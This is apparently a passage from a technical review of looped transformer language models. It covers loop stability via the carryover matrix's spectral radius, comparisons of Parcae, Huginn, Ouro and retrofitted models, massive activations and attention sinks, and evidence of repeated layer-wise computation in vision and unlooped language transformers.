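Both terms contain Δ. If the size of X never exceeds C, and M has size κ, the scores change by at most 2Cκ‖Δ‖/√d. The softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights, changes its output by at most half as much as its input. So

change in attention weights ≤ (Cκ/√d) × ‖Δ‖

All four of the main models that Blayney and colleagues studied normalise the inputs to attention, which keeps C finite.

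The bound applies to consecutive loops, so small changes can still add up over many loops. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. Ouro 1.4B may behave similarly. The distance between its successive states becomes small, but the state doesn't reach a fixed point within 128 loops. Attention can then be nearly identical in neighbouring loops but differ between loops that are far apart.

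### How much of the old state survives a loop

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, split each loop's update into a linear part and a remainder:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R(x(t), e)

Here x(t) is the state after t loops and e is the embedded prompt. The matrix A sets how much of the old state carries over, and B sets how the prompt enters. R covers everything else, including what attention and the MLPs contribute. Dropping R leaves a system that is easy to analyse:

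x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e

This system converges from every starting state only if the *spectral radius* of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. If the state is a single number, the spectral radius is the absolute value of A. The table shows what happens when B e equals 1.

| Loops | A = 0.5, start at 0 | A = 0.5, start at 10 | A = 1.0, start at 0 | A = 1.0, start at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
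| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 2.5 | 4 | 14 |
| 8 | 1.992 | 2.031 | 8 | 18 |

Suppose each loop multiplies the state by A and adds 1, and two runs start 10 apart. With A at 0.5, both runs approach 2 regardless of where they started. With A at 1.0, the state grows by 1 in every loop and the gap between the runs stays at 10. The gap falls below 1% of its original size after 4 loops if A is 0.25, after 7 if A is 0.5, and after 17 if A is 0.75. A smaller spectral radius, which here is A, therefore leaves fewer loops in which the state and the computation performed on it can still change.

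Injection makes the end state depend on the prompt. With a carryover of 0.5, the state would settle at 4 if B e were 2. Without injection, every state would shrink to 0 whatever the prompt, which would be stable but useless. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) requires a useful fixed point both to attract nearby states and to vary with the input.

The radius of A alone doesn't determine whether a complete model's loop is stable, because the layers can counteract the carryover or add to it. If A is 1 but the layers contribute 1 − x/2, the update becomes x/2 + 1, which converges. If A is 0.5 but the layers contribute 0.6x, the state grows by 10% per loop. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) gives a condition that includes the layers. The state is certain to converge to a single fixed point if α × λ is below 1, where α scales the layers' contribution and λ is an upper limit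 on how much they can magnify a difference between two states.

### How designs set the radius

Without injection, the residual connection passes on the whole old state, so A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is exactly 1. Adding the prompt to the state at every loop also gives a radius of 1. In Huginn and the retrofitted models, a learned matrix combines the state with the prompt. The half that multiplies the state acts as A, and nothing in the design limits its radius.

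Blayney and colleagues prove that such a matrix usually starts out stable in a wide model. If its entries are random with standard deviation σ and the state has D dimensions, its spectral radius is about σ√D. The common Xavier initialisation would set σ² to 2/(3D) here, giving a starting radius of about 0.82.

Training can push the radius up. Prairie and colleagues found that the runs that diverged had learned a radius of 1 or more, while those that converged stayed below 1. Their own model, Parcae, can't cross this limit. Its A is diagonal, so each dimension of the state has its own carryover, which the model computes as

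exp(−Δ × α)

with Δ and α both positive. The result always lies between 0 and 1. Parcae also normalises the prompt's embedding before injecting it, which prevented sudden jumps in the loss late in training.

Prairie and colleagues compared three designs at five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001. Parcae trained successfully at all five, a Huginn-style model that normalised its residual stream at only the lowest two, and one without that normalisation at only the lowest. According to Prairie and colleagues, Geiping and colleagues normalised Huginn's stream to keep its training stable. Parcae gets its stability from A instead, which matters for the stages because vectors in its stream can still grow to different lengths.

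Even in a stable loop, the prompt's influence can vary from one pass to the next. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) notes that the state Parcae carries over may partly reinforce or cancel the injected prompt. If the carried state contained −0.4 times the injected signal, the block would receive only 60% of that signal. The paper proposes removing this component from the carried state before each injection, so the prompt enters at the same strength every time.

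The trained models fall into three groups. Blayney and colleagues measured all the radii below except Parcae's, which follows from its design.

| Model | Radius of A | Normalises the residual stream | State settles | Attention stages resemble an unlooped model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted TinyLlama, Llama and OLMo-2 | 0.45, 0.48 and 0.52 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | Below 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
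| Huginn | 0.24 | After every attention and MLP step | Yes | No |
| Ouro 1.4B | Linear analysis does not apply | At the end of every loop | No | Moderately |

Huginn's 0.24 comes from a linear analysis that assumes nothing rescales the stream, but Huginn rescales it twice in every layer. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (Dau, Khuat and Nguyen, 2026) measured Huginn's stability by adding noise to its state and following the disturbance through later loops. With each loop, the disturbance shrank to about 0.892 times its previous size. The loop is still stable, but the disturbance decays much more slowly than a factor of 0.24 would suggest.

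### What untrained blocks do

Blayney and colleagues ran 12-layer blocks with random weights to separate the effects of design from those of training. They copied the normalisation used in Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models, tried each version with and without injection, and averaged over five sets of weights. Most versions settled at a fixed point with injection, but none did without it.

Ouro's arrangement remained unstable even with injection, and Blayney and colleagues don't explain why. Ouro's drift may therefore come from both its normalisation and its lack of injection, in which case adding injection alone wouldn't fix it.

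With the retrofitted models' arrangement, which normalises only the inputs to attention and the MLP, the state grew without limit when there was no input injection. It looked stable because the researchers measured cosine similarity, which ignores length. If a vector has length 1,000 and a loop adds a step of length 10 at right angles to it, its direction changes by only about 0.6 degrees. As the vector grows, each loop changes its direction less, even though the layers add as much as before.

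Depth matters as well: some blocks with this normalisation and with injection began to oscillate when they had 16 layers instead of 12. These tests show how a design tends to behave before training. The trained models broadly fit this pattern, since the ones with injection settle and Ouro doesn't.

### Changing only the radius

The trained models differ in many ways, so Blayney and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They replaced the matrix A in the 140-million-parameter version of Parcae with a single number, set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0. They also trained a version that learned A in the usual way. The number of loops varied randomly during training, with a mean of 8 and a maximum of 16. After training, they ran the models for up to 128 loops.

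At 0.25, the state's length stayed steady and perplexity stayed level beyond the trained range. Every loop after the 16th had a mixing profile close to the 16th's. At 1.0, the state kept growing, perplexity rose outside the trained range, and the mixing profile drifted far from its trained shape.

This is the best evidence that stability helps to preserve stages, because the models had the same training and almost the same design. It doesn't show that the drift in the stages made the predictions worse, because a radius of 1.0 could cause both separately, for example by producing states that the coda had never received in training. The experiment also covers only one small model size.

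With a carryover of 0.25, only a quarter of the old state passes directly into the next loop, and about 6% into the one after that. Unless the layers write the information again, each loop has to rebuild most of its state from the prompt, so it is likely to repeat the same steps. A low carryover could also make it harder to carry an intermediate result forward. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* warns that a loop that contracts too strongly is limited in what it can compute, and Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

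A settled loop also stops improving. Prairie and colleagues found that Parcae's gains from extra loops levelled off near the average number used in training. For T loops, its loss followed the curve

L(T) = L∞ + Z × exp(−zT)

where L∞ is the level it approaches, and Z and z are fitted constants. Stability let the model run longer without getting worse, but it didn't turn the extra loops into better predictions.

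Some models are designed to settle. *Fixed-Point Reasoning* describes a model that stops looping when its state converges, so it can use more loops on harder sudoku, maze and state-tracking problems. The loops before convergence can therefore still do work that depends on the problem. *Solve the Loop* describes a model that proposes an output and then solves for a fixed point directly. After training, the first proposal is so close to the fixed point that removing the solver does little harm. Such a model has little need for different stages across loops, because the first proposal leaves almost nothing to do.

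### Beyond the trained number of loops

Blayney and colleagues also ran Ouro 1.4B and retrofitted Llama for more loops than they were trained with. The mixing scores of retrofitted Llama's layers quickly became constant. The scores of Ouro's layers kept changing, and in later loops its profile was far from the one it had in training. Ouro's stages therefore repeat only in loops near its trained depth.

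Ouro's benchmark scores also decline past its four trained loops. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reports that the 1.4B base model got worse in loops 5 to 8, while the 2.6B model's decline varied between tasks. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that performance falls sharply after the best loop count, especially in Ouro. In contrast, Huginn's performance stays level or improves when the model runs past its trained depth.

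Part of the contrast comes from how far each model runs beyond its trained depth. Loop 128 is 32 times Ouro's trained depth but only four times retrofitted Llama's. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, show that comparing such models at the same loop count can be misleading. They compared a six-layer block trained with four loops and a 24-layer stack trained to run once on a logic-circuit evaluation task. When both ran 32 times, the looped model scored 0.907 and the stack 0.490. When each ran at eight times its trained depth, the scores were 0.907 and 0.828, a difference too small to detect with six training runs per design. The Parcae experiment avoids this problem because all its models were trained with the same range of loops.

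A few states in stable models never settle at a single point. Geiping and colleagues noticed that some of Huginn's token states circle indefinitely (orbits) and others keep drifting in one direction (sliders). Blayney and colleagues looked for both across the whole GSM8K test set. Without a system prompt, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle, and 0.76% of questions contained at least one such token. With a long system prompt describing Huginn's character, the share of tokens rose to 0.14%. With padding of the same length instead, it was 0.05%, so the increase isn't due to length alone.

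The detection thresholds were chosen by eye, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But orbits don't seem to disrupt the stages. In the Huginn example with the largest orbit, the share of heads using the first token as a sink varied somewhat, but the attention profile within each loop remained very consistent.

### Why Huginn lacks the usual attention stages

When a looped model settles, its pattern repeats from loop to loop, but that pattern may not resemble an ordinary transformer's. Huginn's pattern doesn't, and Blayney and colleagues attribute this to the way Huginn normalises its residual stream, which stops massive activations from forming.

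*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these activations arise in unlooped models such as Llama and Qwen. One or two early layers, usually through their MLPs, write extreme values into a few dimensions of a token's vector. Later layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the values persist until one or a few late layers cancel them by writing values of the opposite sign. In between, many heads can use that token as an attention sink.

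Huginn breaks this chain at the second step. After each attention or MLP step, it normalises every token's vector h roughly as follows:

h → √D × h/‖h‖

After normalisation, every vector has the same length apart from learned scale factors, so no token can dominate the stream. With 100 vectors of equal length, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' bound guarantees only that a single direction holds at least 1% of the total squared length. The stream could still be compressed, but not because of an oversized token.

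Ouro normalises its residual stream only at the end of each loop, so extreme values can build up over the 24 layers before then. This may be why Ouro's attention looks more like Llama's than Huginn's attention does.

### Silencing one MLP

Blayney and colleagues tested this explanation in retrofitted Llama, which does have the usual stages. They set the output of the second layer's MLP to zero because that MLP produces the model's massive activations. After this change, the attention profile no longer resembled that of the unlooped model.

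The second layer is part of the four-layer prelude, which runs only once, so a single change before the loop was enough to disrupt the pattern inside it. The change most likely affected the loop through input injection, which feeds the prelude's output, including any massive activations, into the block at every loop.

Blayney and colleagues silenced an MLP for every token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues intervened more narrowly on Llama 3 8B, removing only what an MLP added to the first token. The MLP that Blayney and colleagues silenced presumably has other functions, and losing it could also have altered later attention. Silencing a different MLP that doesn't create massive activations would show how much of the effect came from general damage.

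Evidence from unlooped models gives some support to the proposed order of events. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations appeared two layers before attention sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama. However, the paper concludes that the direction of cause and effect depends on the architecture.

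A stronger challenge comes from Sun and colleagues, who trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation. They measured the largest activation and the sink ratio, which reflects how common attention sinks are.

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to attention and MLP | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Inputs and outputs of both | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
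| Queries, keys and outputs | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| A bounded function applied to each value separately | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The last three models had much smaller activations but almost as many sinks, or more. A model trained without large activations from the start can learn another way to create sinks. Removing large activations from a trained model is different, because its heads have already learned to rely on them.

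So Huginn's normalisation explains its missing compression better than its missing attention stages. Huginn normalises the stream itself, which Sun and colleagues didn't test, and a sink ratio doesn't show how attention changes with depth. Training Huginn's design with and without that normalisation would test the explanation directly. Huginn's four-layer block might also be too short for the usual pattern, whatever the normalisation.

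The explanation also covers only stages defined by attention, not the gradual improvement in what probes can read from Huginn. Allowing massive activations isn't enough to produce the older sequence of stages, since Parcae allows them and follows a different sequence.

### Settled states and readable states

A model trained with a varying number of loops might learn to settle so that it can stop at any point. Huginn was trained this way and does settle, but Dau and colleagues found that varying the loop count doesn't necessarily have this effect.

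The researchers used Sona, a 543-million-parameter model trained on mathematics. Sona runs two blocks four times each, and its original training always used all eight passes. They trained two copies of one checkpoint for 1,000 more steps, one with the usual eight passes and the other with a random number from one to eight. They then measured how much each copy amplified or reduced noise from pass to pass, and how well the output step was calibrated after fewer passes.

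| Model | Change in noise per pass | Share of the loss from stopping early that recalibration removes |
|---|---|---|
| Sona before the extra training | × 1.067 | 29.9% |
| Sona, always eight passes | × 1.069 | 27.3% |
| Sona, one to eight passes | × 1.053 | 5.1% |
| Huginn | × 0.892 | −0.6% |

Recalibration, which rescales the output probabilities by a single number for each depth, removed much of the apparent harm from stopping the fixed-depth model early. Part of that harm therefore came from an output step that had never received the states produced by stopping early. Training with varied depths almost eliminated this mismatch but barely changed the response to noise, which still grew by about 5% per pass. But the extra training was short, so a model trained with random depths from the start might behave differently.

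The choice of depths also mattered. Dau and colleagues first varied the number of passes through each block separately, so the model always used both blocks. When they later stopped it inside the first block, the mismatch remained because the output step had still never received states from there.

Prairie and colleagues also found that a stable loop does not ensure that the coda can read the state after any number of loops. With A constrained, their 140-million-parameter model trained successfully and had a loss of 2.97 at eight loops, but 8.99 at one. When they drew the number of loops separately for each text instead of once per small batch, the loss at one loop fell to 3.38, while the loss at eight stayed about the same. Even with a stable design, the coda needs training on states from different loops.

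Dau and colleagues' measurements also help explain why Huginn tolerates early stopping. Relative to the state, its updates shrank from 0.92 at the start to 0.019 at the end of 32 loops. Stopping after 16 loops raised the loss by less than 0.002 nats. Huginn was the only model they tested that reduced noise, but they didn't test Parcae or the retrofitted models, which also settle.

### Agreement between training and use

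Viakhirev and colleagues tested whether normalising the state between loops lets a model run past its trained depth. They removed this step from the released Ouro models but kept it before the final output, so that a one-loop run was unchanged. On the circuit task, where guessing scores 0.5, the intact Ouro 2.6B scored 0.642 with four loops and 0.583 with 32. Without normalisation between loops, it scored 0.530 with one loop, 0.058 with three and zero with four.

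A score of zero on a question with two possible answers means the model was no longer giving either of them. This happened because the output step was receiving states unlike those it was trained on. An exploding state wasn't the cause, since its length never rose much above twice its one-loop value.

That result could suggest that looped models need normalisation between loops. To check, Viakhirev and colleagues trained small models with and without it. They used a six-layer block, four loops and 16 training runs for each design. The table gives average accuracy on the circuit task.

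| Loops when tested | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With normalisation between loops | 0.492 | 0.713 | 0.963 | 0.772 | 0.618 | 0.584 |
| Without it | 0.790 | 0.948 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.932 |

Models trained without the normalisation did better at every depth, and the gap was smallest at the depth used in training. Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that a model has to run with the same kind of loop it trained with. Using the same kind of loop isn't sufficient, though, since the models with normalisation also did so and still did worse with fewer or more than four loops.

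In the models without normalisation, the state grew to 4.84 times its original length over the tested loops, yet accuracy stayed high. Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that this growth stabilises the loop, because each update becomes smaller relative to the state. The same effect made Blayney and colleagues' untrained blocks look settled when they weren't. Growth may still stabilise the next loop if its layers normalise their inputs, because they then respond mainly to the state's direction, which barely changes.

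But in the Parcae experiment, a growing state went with worse predictions and drifting stages, so growth in the state's length is a poor test of whether a looped model will keep working. The two studies differ in tasks, training schedules and how far past the trained depth they tested, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Viakhirev and colleagues measured accuracy but not attention profiles, so we don't know whether their small models kept the same stages.

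In small models trained with the normalisation, removing it lowered accuracy on the circuit task. Retraining only the output step recovered about a third of the lost accuracy, and further training of that step brought almost no improvement. Also retraining the last layer of the block recovered all the lost accuracy, which locates the damage in these two parts. The last layer has to produce a state that suits both the output step and the next loop, so the late stage of the block may be especially sensitive to changes in how the loops connect.

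## Repeated computation inside transformers that were never looped

An ordinary transformer has no loop, but several neighbouring layers may still do nearly the same thing to the residual stream. A stage would then be a run of similar steps, and one repeated block could replace the whole run. Looping would be compatible with stages, because a model could loop within one stage and switch to new weights for the next.

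### Phases in vision transformers

In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) propose the block-recurrent hypothesis, which is that a few distinct blocks, applied repeatedly, can replace all L layers of a trained vision transformer. The first block runs n₁ times, the next n₂ times, and so on, for a total of L runs, so the amount of computation stays the same. The rewritten model must also reproduce the original's state after every layer, which prevents a single block from doing all the computation at the end.

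They first compared each token's vectors at every pair of layers, using cosine similarity. In models of different sizes and training objectives, the layers fell into a few contiguous groups, or phases, with states more similar within a group than between groups.

To locate the boundaries, they divide the layers into k runs and choose the division with the highest score:

score = Σ (sum of similarities within a run / n²), summed over the k runs

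Here n is the number of layers in a run, and the sum covers all n² pairs, including each layer with itself. Suppose a four-layer model has a similarity of 0.9 between layers 1 and 2 and between layers 3 and 4, and 0.3 between all other pairs. A boundary after layer 2 scores 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90, and a boundary after layer 1 scores 1.00 + 0.67 = 1.67. The boundary therefore belongs after layer 2.

This method always returns k phases, and the researchers choose k, so it can't show how many phases a model has.

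### Replacing twelve layers with two, three or four

Layers can produce similar states without doing similar work, because a layer that changes the residual stream only slightly leaves it similar, whatever that change does. Jacobs and colleagues therefore trained surrogate models, called Raptor, that replace each phase of a pretrained model with one repeated block.

Their main test used the 12-layer version of DINOv2. With three blocks, the phases were layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12. Each block first learned to predict the next layer's state from the correct previous state, and then from its own earlier predictions. The researchers then joined the blocks and trained them together. They compared the surrogates with the original by training simple output layers for three tasks.

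| Model | Classifying images, accuracy | Labelling every pixel, overlap score | Estimating distance, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two repeated blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Three repeated blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Four repeated blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| Original, 12 layers | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |

The two-block surrogate keeps 96% of the original's classification accuracy, and the three-block surrogate keeps 98%. The surrogates lose more on tasks that need detail at every location. The three-block surrogate keeps only about 91% of the pixel-labelling score, and the smaller DINOv2, which has roughly as many parameters, beats every surrogate on both tasks of this kind. The training put extra weight on the class token in the last block, which may partly explain the difference.

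The blocks also don't do exactly the same thing each time they run, because a small network receives the layer number and rescales what attention and the MLP add to the residual stream. Adding this network raised the accuracy of a partly trained three-block surrogate from 72.7% to 75.2%, so most of the accuracy at that stage of training didn't depend on it.

Training on the correct previous states alone gave only 3.9% accuracy. A block can imitate each step fairly well and still fail when it runs on its own output, because small errors build up.

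### Whether the boundaries matter

If the phases reflect real differences in work, surrogates should do better when their blocks change at the phase boundaries. Jacobs and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer trained to sort small photographs into 100 classes. Surrogates with the calculated boundaries often beat those with random ones by more than one standard deviation. The calculated boundaries therefore help, although some other divisions may work about as well.

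Jacobs and colleagues also replaced one, two or three of DINOv2's layers with copies of other layers. Accuracy held up when the copy came from the same phase and collapsed when it came from a different one. This is more direct evidence because it uses the original model's weights. But layers in the same phase are also closer together, and neighbouring layers may be easier to exchange regardless of phase. A fairer test would compare swaps over equal distances, such as layers 6 and 7 within a phase and layers 7 and 8 across a boundary. Jacobs and colleagues don't describe such a control.

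In a larger DINOv2 model, the speed at which token vectors changed direction shifted abruptly at the phase boundaries. This is weaker evidence for the boundaries than it seems, because the speed is calculated from the cosine similarity between consecutive layers, which the method for finding boundaries also uses.

The states of Bulat and colleagues' single repeated block matched DINOv2's only up to layer 7, which is also where the first phase ends in the two-block and three-block surrogates. This may be a coincidence, but it independently hints that one block can imitate a single phase and struggles to imitate the next.

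### What training adds

Jacobs and colleagues found that stochastic depth makes layers easier to replace. This method skips random layers during training, so each layer has to work even when its neighbours are missing. Higher skipping rates made the states at different layers more similar and the surrogates more faithful, until the rate reached 0.7 and training became erratic.

However, surrogates reproduced the states of untrained vision transformers even better than those of trained ones, so a good surrogate is not evidence that training taught the model to repeat a computation. Residual connections don't fully explain this result, since removing them from an untrained model made its states only slightly harder to reproduce.

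Layers may start out much alike, with training creating the boundaries between phases. That would fit both results, but the ease of building a surrogate doesn't test it. To test it, researchers would need to measure whether swapping layers across a boundary disturbs the residual stream more than swapping layers inside a phase, both before and after training.

### Language models grown by copying layers

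Kapl and colleagues grow models during training by copying middle layers, so some layers are known to have started as copies. The version called LIDAS copies layers from the exact centre of the stack. They compared LIDAS with ordinary and looped models at their 1.7-billion-parameter model size, all with an effective depth of 24.

| Model | Distinct layers | Loss on new text | Simple reasoning tasks |
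|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 1.96 | 34.6% |
| Grown (LIDAS) | 24 | 1.96 | 48.0% |
| Four layers looped six times | 4 | 2.12 | 33.8% |
| Four layers looped four times, with four before and four after | 12 | 2.05 | 39.9% |

The reasoning tasks are copying sequences of words and following assignments such as a = 3, c = a. The grown model predicts text as well as the ordinary one and does much better on these tasks, using about 80% as much training computation.

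The grown model shares a four-layer attention cycle with the looped models, which is one sign that it repeats computation. Kapl and colleagues also found that one layer in each group of four depends directly on most of the layers before it, which suggests that the layer gathers earlier results. In the ordinary model, this dependence had no clear pattern. All these grown and looped models use four-layer blocks, so growing a model in blocks of three or six would test whether the cycle follows the block size.

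Both kinds of model also rely more on their late layers. Kapl and colleagues read predictions from intermediate layers with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained translation for each layer. On the assignment task, the ordinary model's accuracy levelled off earlier, while the grown and looped models kept improving until late in the stack. Kapl and colleagues take this as a sign of iterative computation. But a model whose 24 layers each did a different necessary job would show the same pattern, so the cycle is better evidence of repetition.

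The strongest evidence comes from looping the grown models after training. When Kapl and colleagues repeated four middle layers without changing any weights, accuracy on copying real words as much as doubled. The first extra pass produced the largest gain, and two extra passes usually gave the highest accuracy, but further passes often reduced it. The ordinary model rarely benefited. How well layers tolerate repetition therefore depends on how the model was trained as well as on where the layers are.

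An ordinary model can learn to benefit from repetition. During a final phase of training on mathematics-heavy text, Kapl and colleagues ran one four-layer block an extra time. The ordinary model then scored 12.6% on GSM8K, compared with 10.6% after the same training without the extra pass. The grown model scored 17.4%, compared with 13.3%.

Shen, Zhao and Li (2026), in *One Model, Two Paths*, found that training a pretrained model only for looped output made its single-pass predictions worse. Scoring both the looped and single-pass outputs during training greatly reduced the damage. This suggests that the weights that suit one pass are close, but not identical, to those that suit several.

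### Repeating layers in a frozen language model

If an ordinary language model already contains runs of similar steps, it should tolerate some repetition of its layers without further training. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. They skipped or repeated each contiguous block of layers and measured accuracy on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

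Skipping or repeating blocks that included layers from both sides of layer 6 caused accuracy to collapse. Repeating layers 18–22 improved accuracy, and skipping layers after layer 25 did little harm. Comparing the predictions read from each layer showed the same two boundaries, at layers 6 and 25. This pattern resembles the phases in vision transformers, but the evidence comes from one model and one benchmark.

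In six models, Westerhoff and colleagues also searched for the best combination of skipped and repeated layers for each question. Combining skipping and repeating corrected more wrong answers than either alone, and harder questions needed more repetition. But the search checks each attempt against the correct answer, so some successes may be lucky guesses. On one benchmark, the combinations depended on the position of the correct option rather than its content. When a separate network had to choose a combination without knowing the answer, its first choice in their main setup was always the ordinary forward pass.

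Simply repeating layers often lowers accuracy, even in the middle of a model. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, ran each window of layers in Gemma 2 2B three times, and every choice lowered accuracy on a pronoun-resolution test. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found that running a block of layers six times lowered average accuracy on 16 tasks by 17.7 percentage points. The layers after the block had never received the states produced by this repetition during training.

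### Smaller steps instead of extra ones

Both groups got better results by keeping the looped state close to the original. Chen and colleagues divide each update by the number of loops. If g is the block and K is the number of loops, each loop computes

x′ = x + (g(x) − x)/K

For example, if a block moves its input halfway to 4, one normal pass from 0 gives 2, and two give 3. With K = 2, each of the two passes applies half the update, so the state goes to 1 and then to 1.75, close to the 2 that the later layers normally receive. If the block added the same amount wherever it started, the looped result would be identical to the original. Any benefit must therefore come from recalculating the update partway through. Chen and colleagues' main method stays even closer to the original because it averages this result with the output of one normal pass.

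Evidence that a model tolerates two half-size steps does not show that it can repeat a whole stage.

The number of looped layers also affects accuracy. The table shows how average accuracy on the 16 tasks changed when Chen and colleagues looped different numbers of layers in Qwen3 1.7B with two half-size steps.

| Layers looped | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
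| Change in percentage points | +0.18 | +0.06 | +0.21 | +0.55 | −0.82 | −0.63 | −27.73 |

Position matters less within the middle layers. In Qwen3 4B, 13 of the 16 four-layer windows tested improved the average, at depths from about 19% to 83%. The best window was usually centred between 45% and 60% of depth. Lys and colleagues also found the best windows at about 40–60%.

Looping produced small gains in Lys and colleagues' tests. Averaging the looped states with the original raised Gemma 2 2B's GSM8K score from 25.0% to 26.0%, with an uncertainty of about 1.2 points on each score. Most of their other differences were also within the uncertainty. Random noise of the same size usually did slightly worse than looping, which suggests that the direction of the extra update matters, but those differences were also small.

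Chen and colleagues report larger improvements, including a rise from 57.1% to 59.8% for Qwen3 4B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They say they did not tune the method for each model and benchmark, but their appendix describes a search through about 720 combinations of settings and test cases. Their test on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is more reliable because they fixed the settings beforehand. The main method improved eight benchmarks in a 19-task suite by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

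Their explanation for the gains is also doubtful. They treat each block as one large step along a smooth path, which smaller steps would follow more accurately. But the later layers learned to work with the result of the large step. When Chen and colleagues tried three more accurate ways of following the path, the model's average accuracy was 0.65 to 0.92 points lower than with simple half-size steps.

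Methods designed to reach a fixed point faster didn't beat the half-size steps either. One came within about 0.1 points, but another fell 18 points short. Chen and colleagues conclude that the repeated block doesn't pull its state towards a fixed point. The middle of an ordinary model differs in this respect from the trained loops in Huginn and Parcae. Its layers may do similar work, but training hasn't prepared them to run indefinitely.

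### Which layers need their own weights

The middle layers of language models tolerate repetition better than the first and last layers do. This is consistent with the experiments that deleted or swapped layers in ordinary models, and with Kapl and colleagues' finding that a looped model withstands changes in layer order better when it has separate layers at both ends. It therefore makes sense to loop the middle layers and give the first and last layers their own weights.

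Qwen3 collapses when all 28 of its layers run twice, but this shows only that the frozen model is unprepared for its first layer to receive a state partly made of the last layer's output, which never happened in training. A model trained this way could still share those weights. Ouro runs its entire stack four times and works well. The first and last layers therefore seem to benefit more from separate weights than the middle layers do, but don't strictly require them.

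Vision transformers may also follow a different pattern. Going from two blocks to three in the DINOv2 surrogate splits the late layers, 8–12, into two runs and raises classification accuracy by 1.8 points. Going from three to four splits the early layers, 1–7, and raises accuracy by only 0.2 points. Some of that difference may be due to diminishing returns from adding blocks, but the results don't suggest that the earliest layers especially need their own weights. The surrogates keep DINOv2's original step for turning image patches into vectors, which may already do some of the early processing.

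None of the surrogates shows that the original model loops. Jacobs and colleagues trained new weights to imitate the old layers, and a wide enough block can imitate several different layers by responding differently to different states. Their swaps of original layers come closer to testing this, but the swaps replaced at most three layers at a time. A stricter test would run one of DINOv2's own first seven layers seven times, without retraining, and check whether the stream still passes through the same states.
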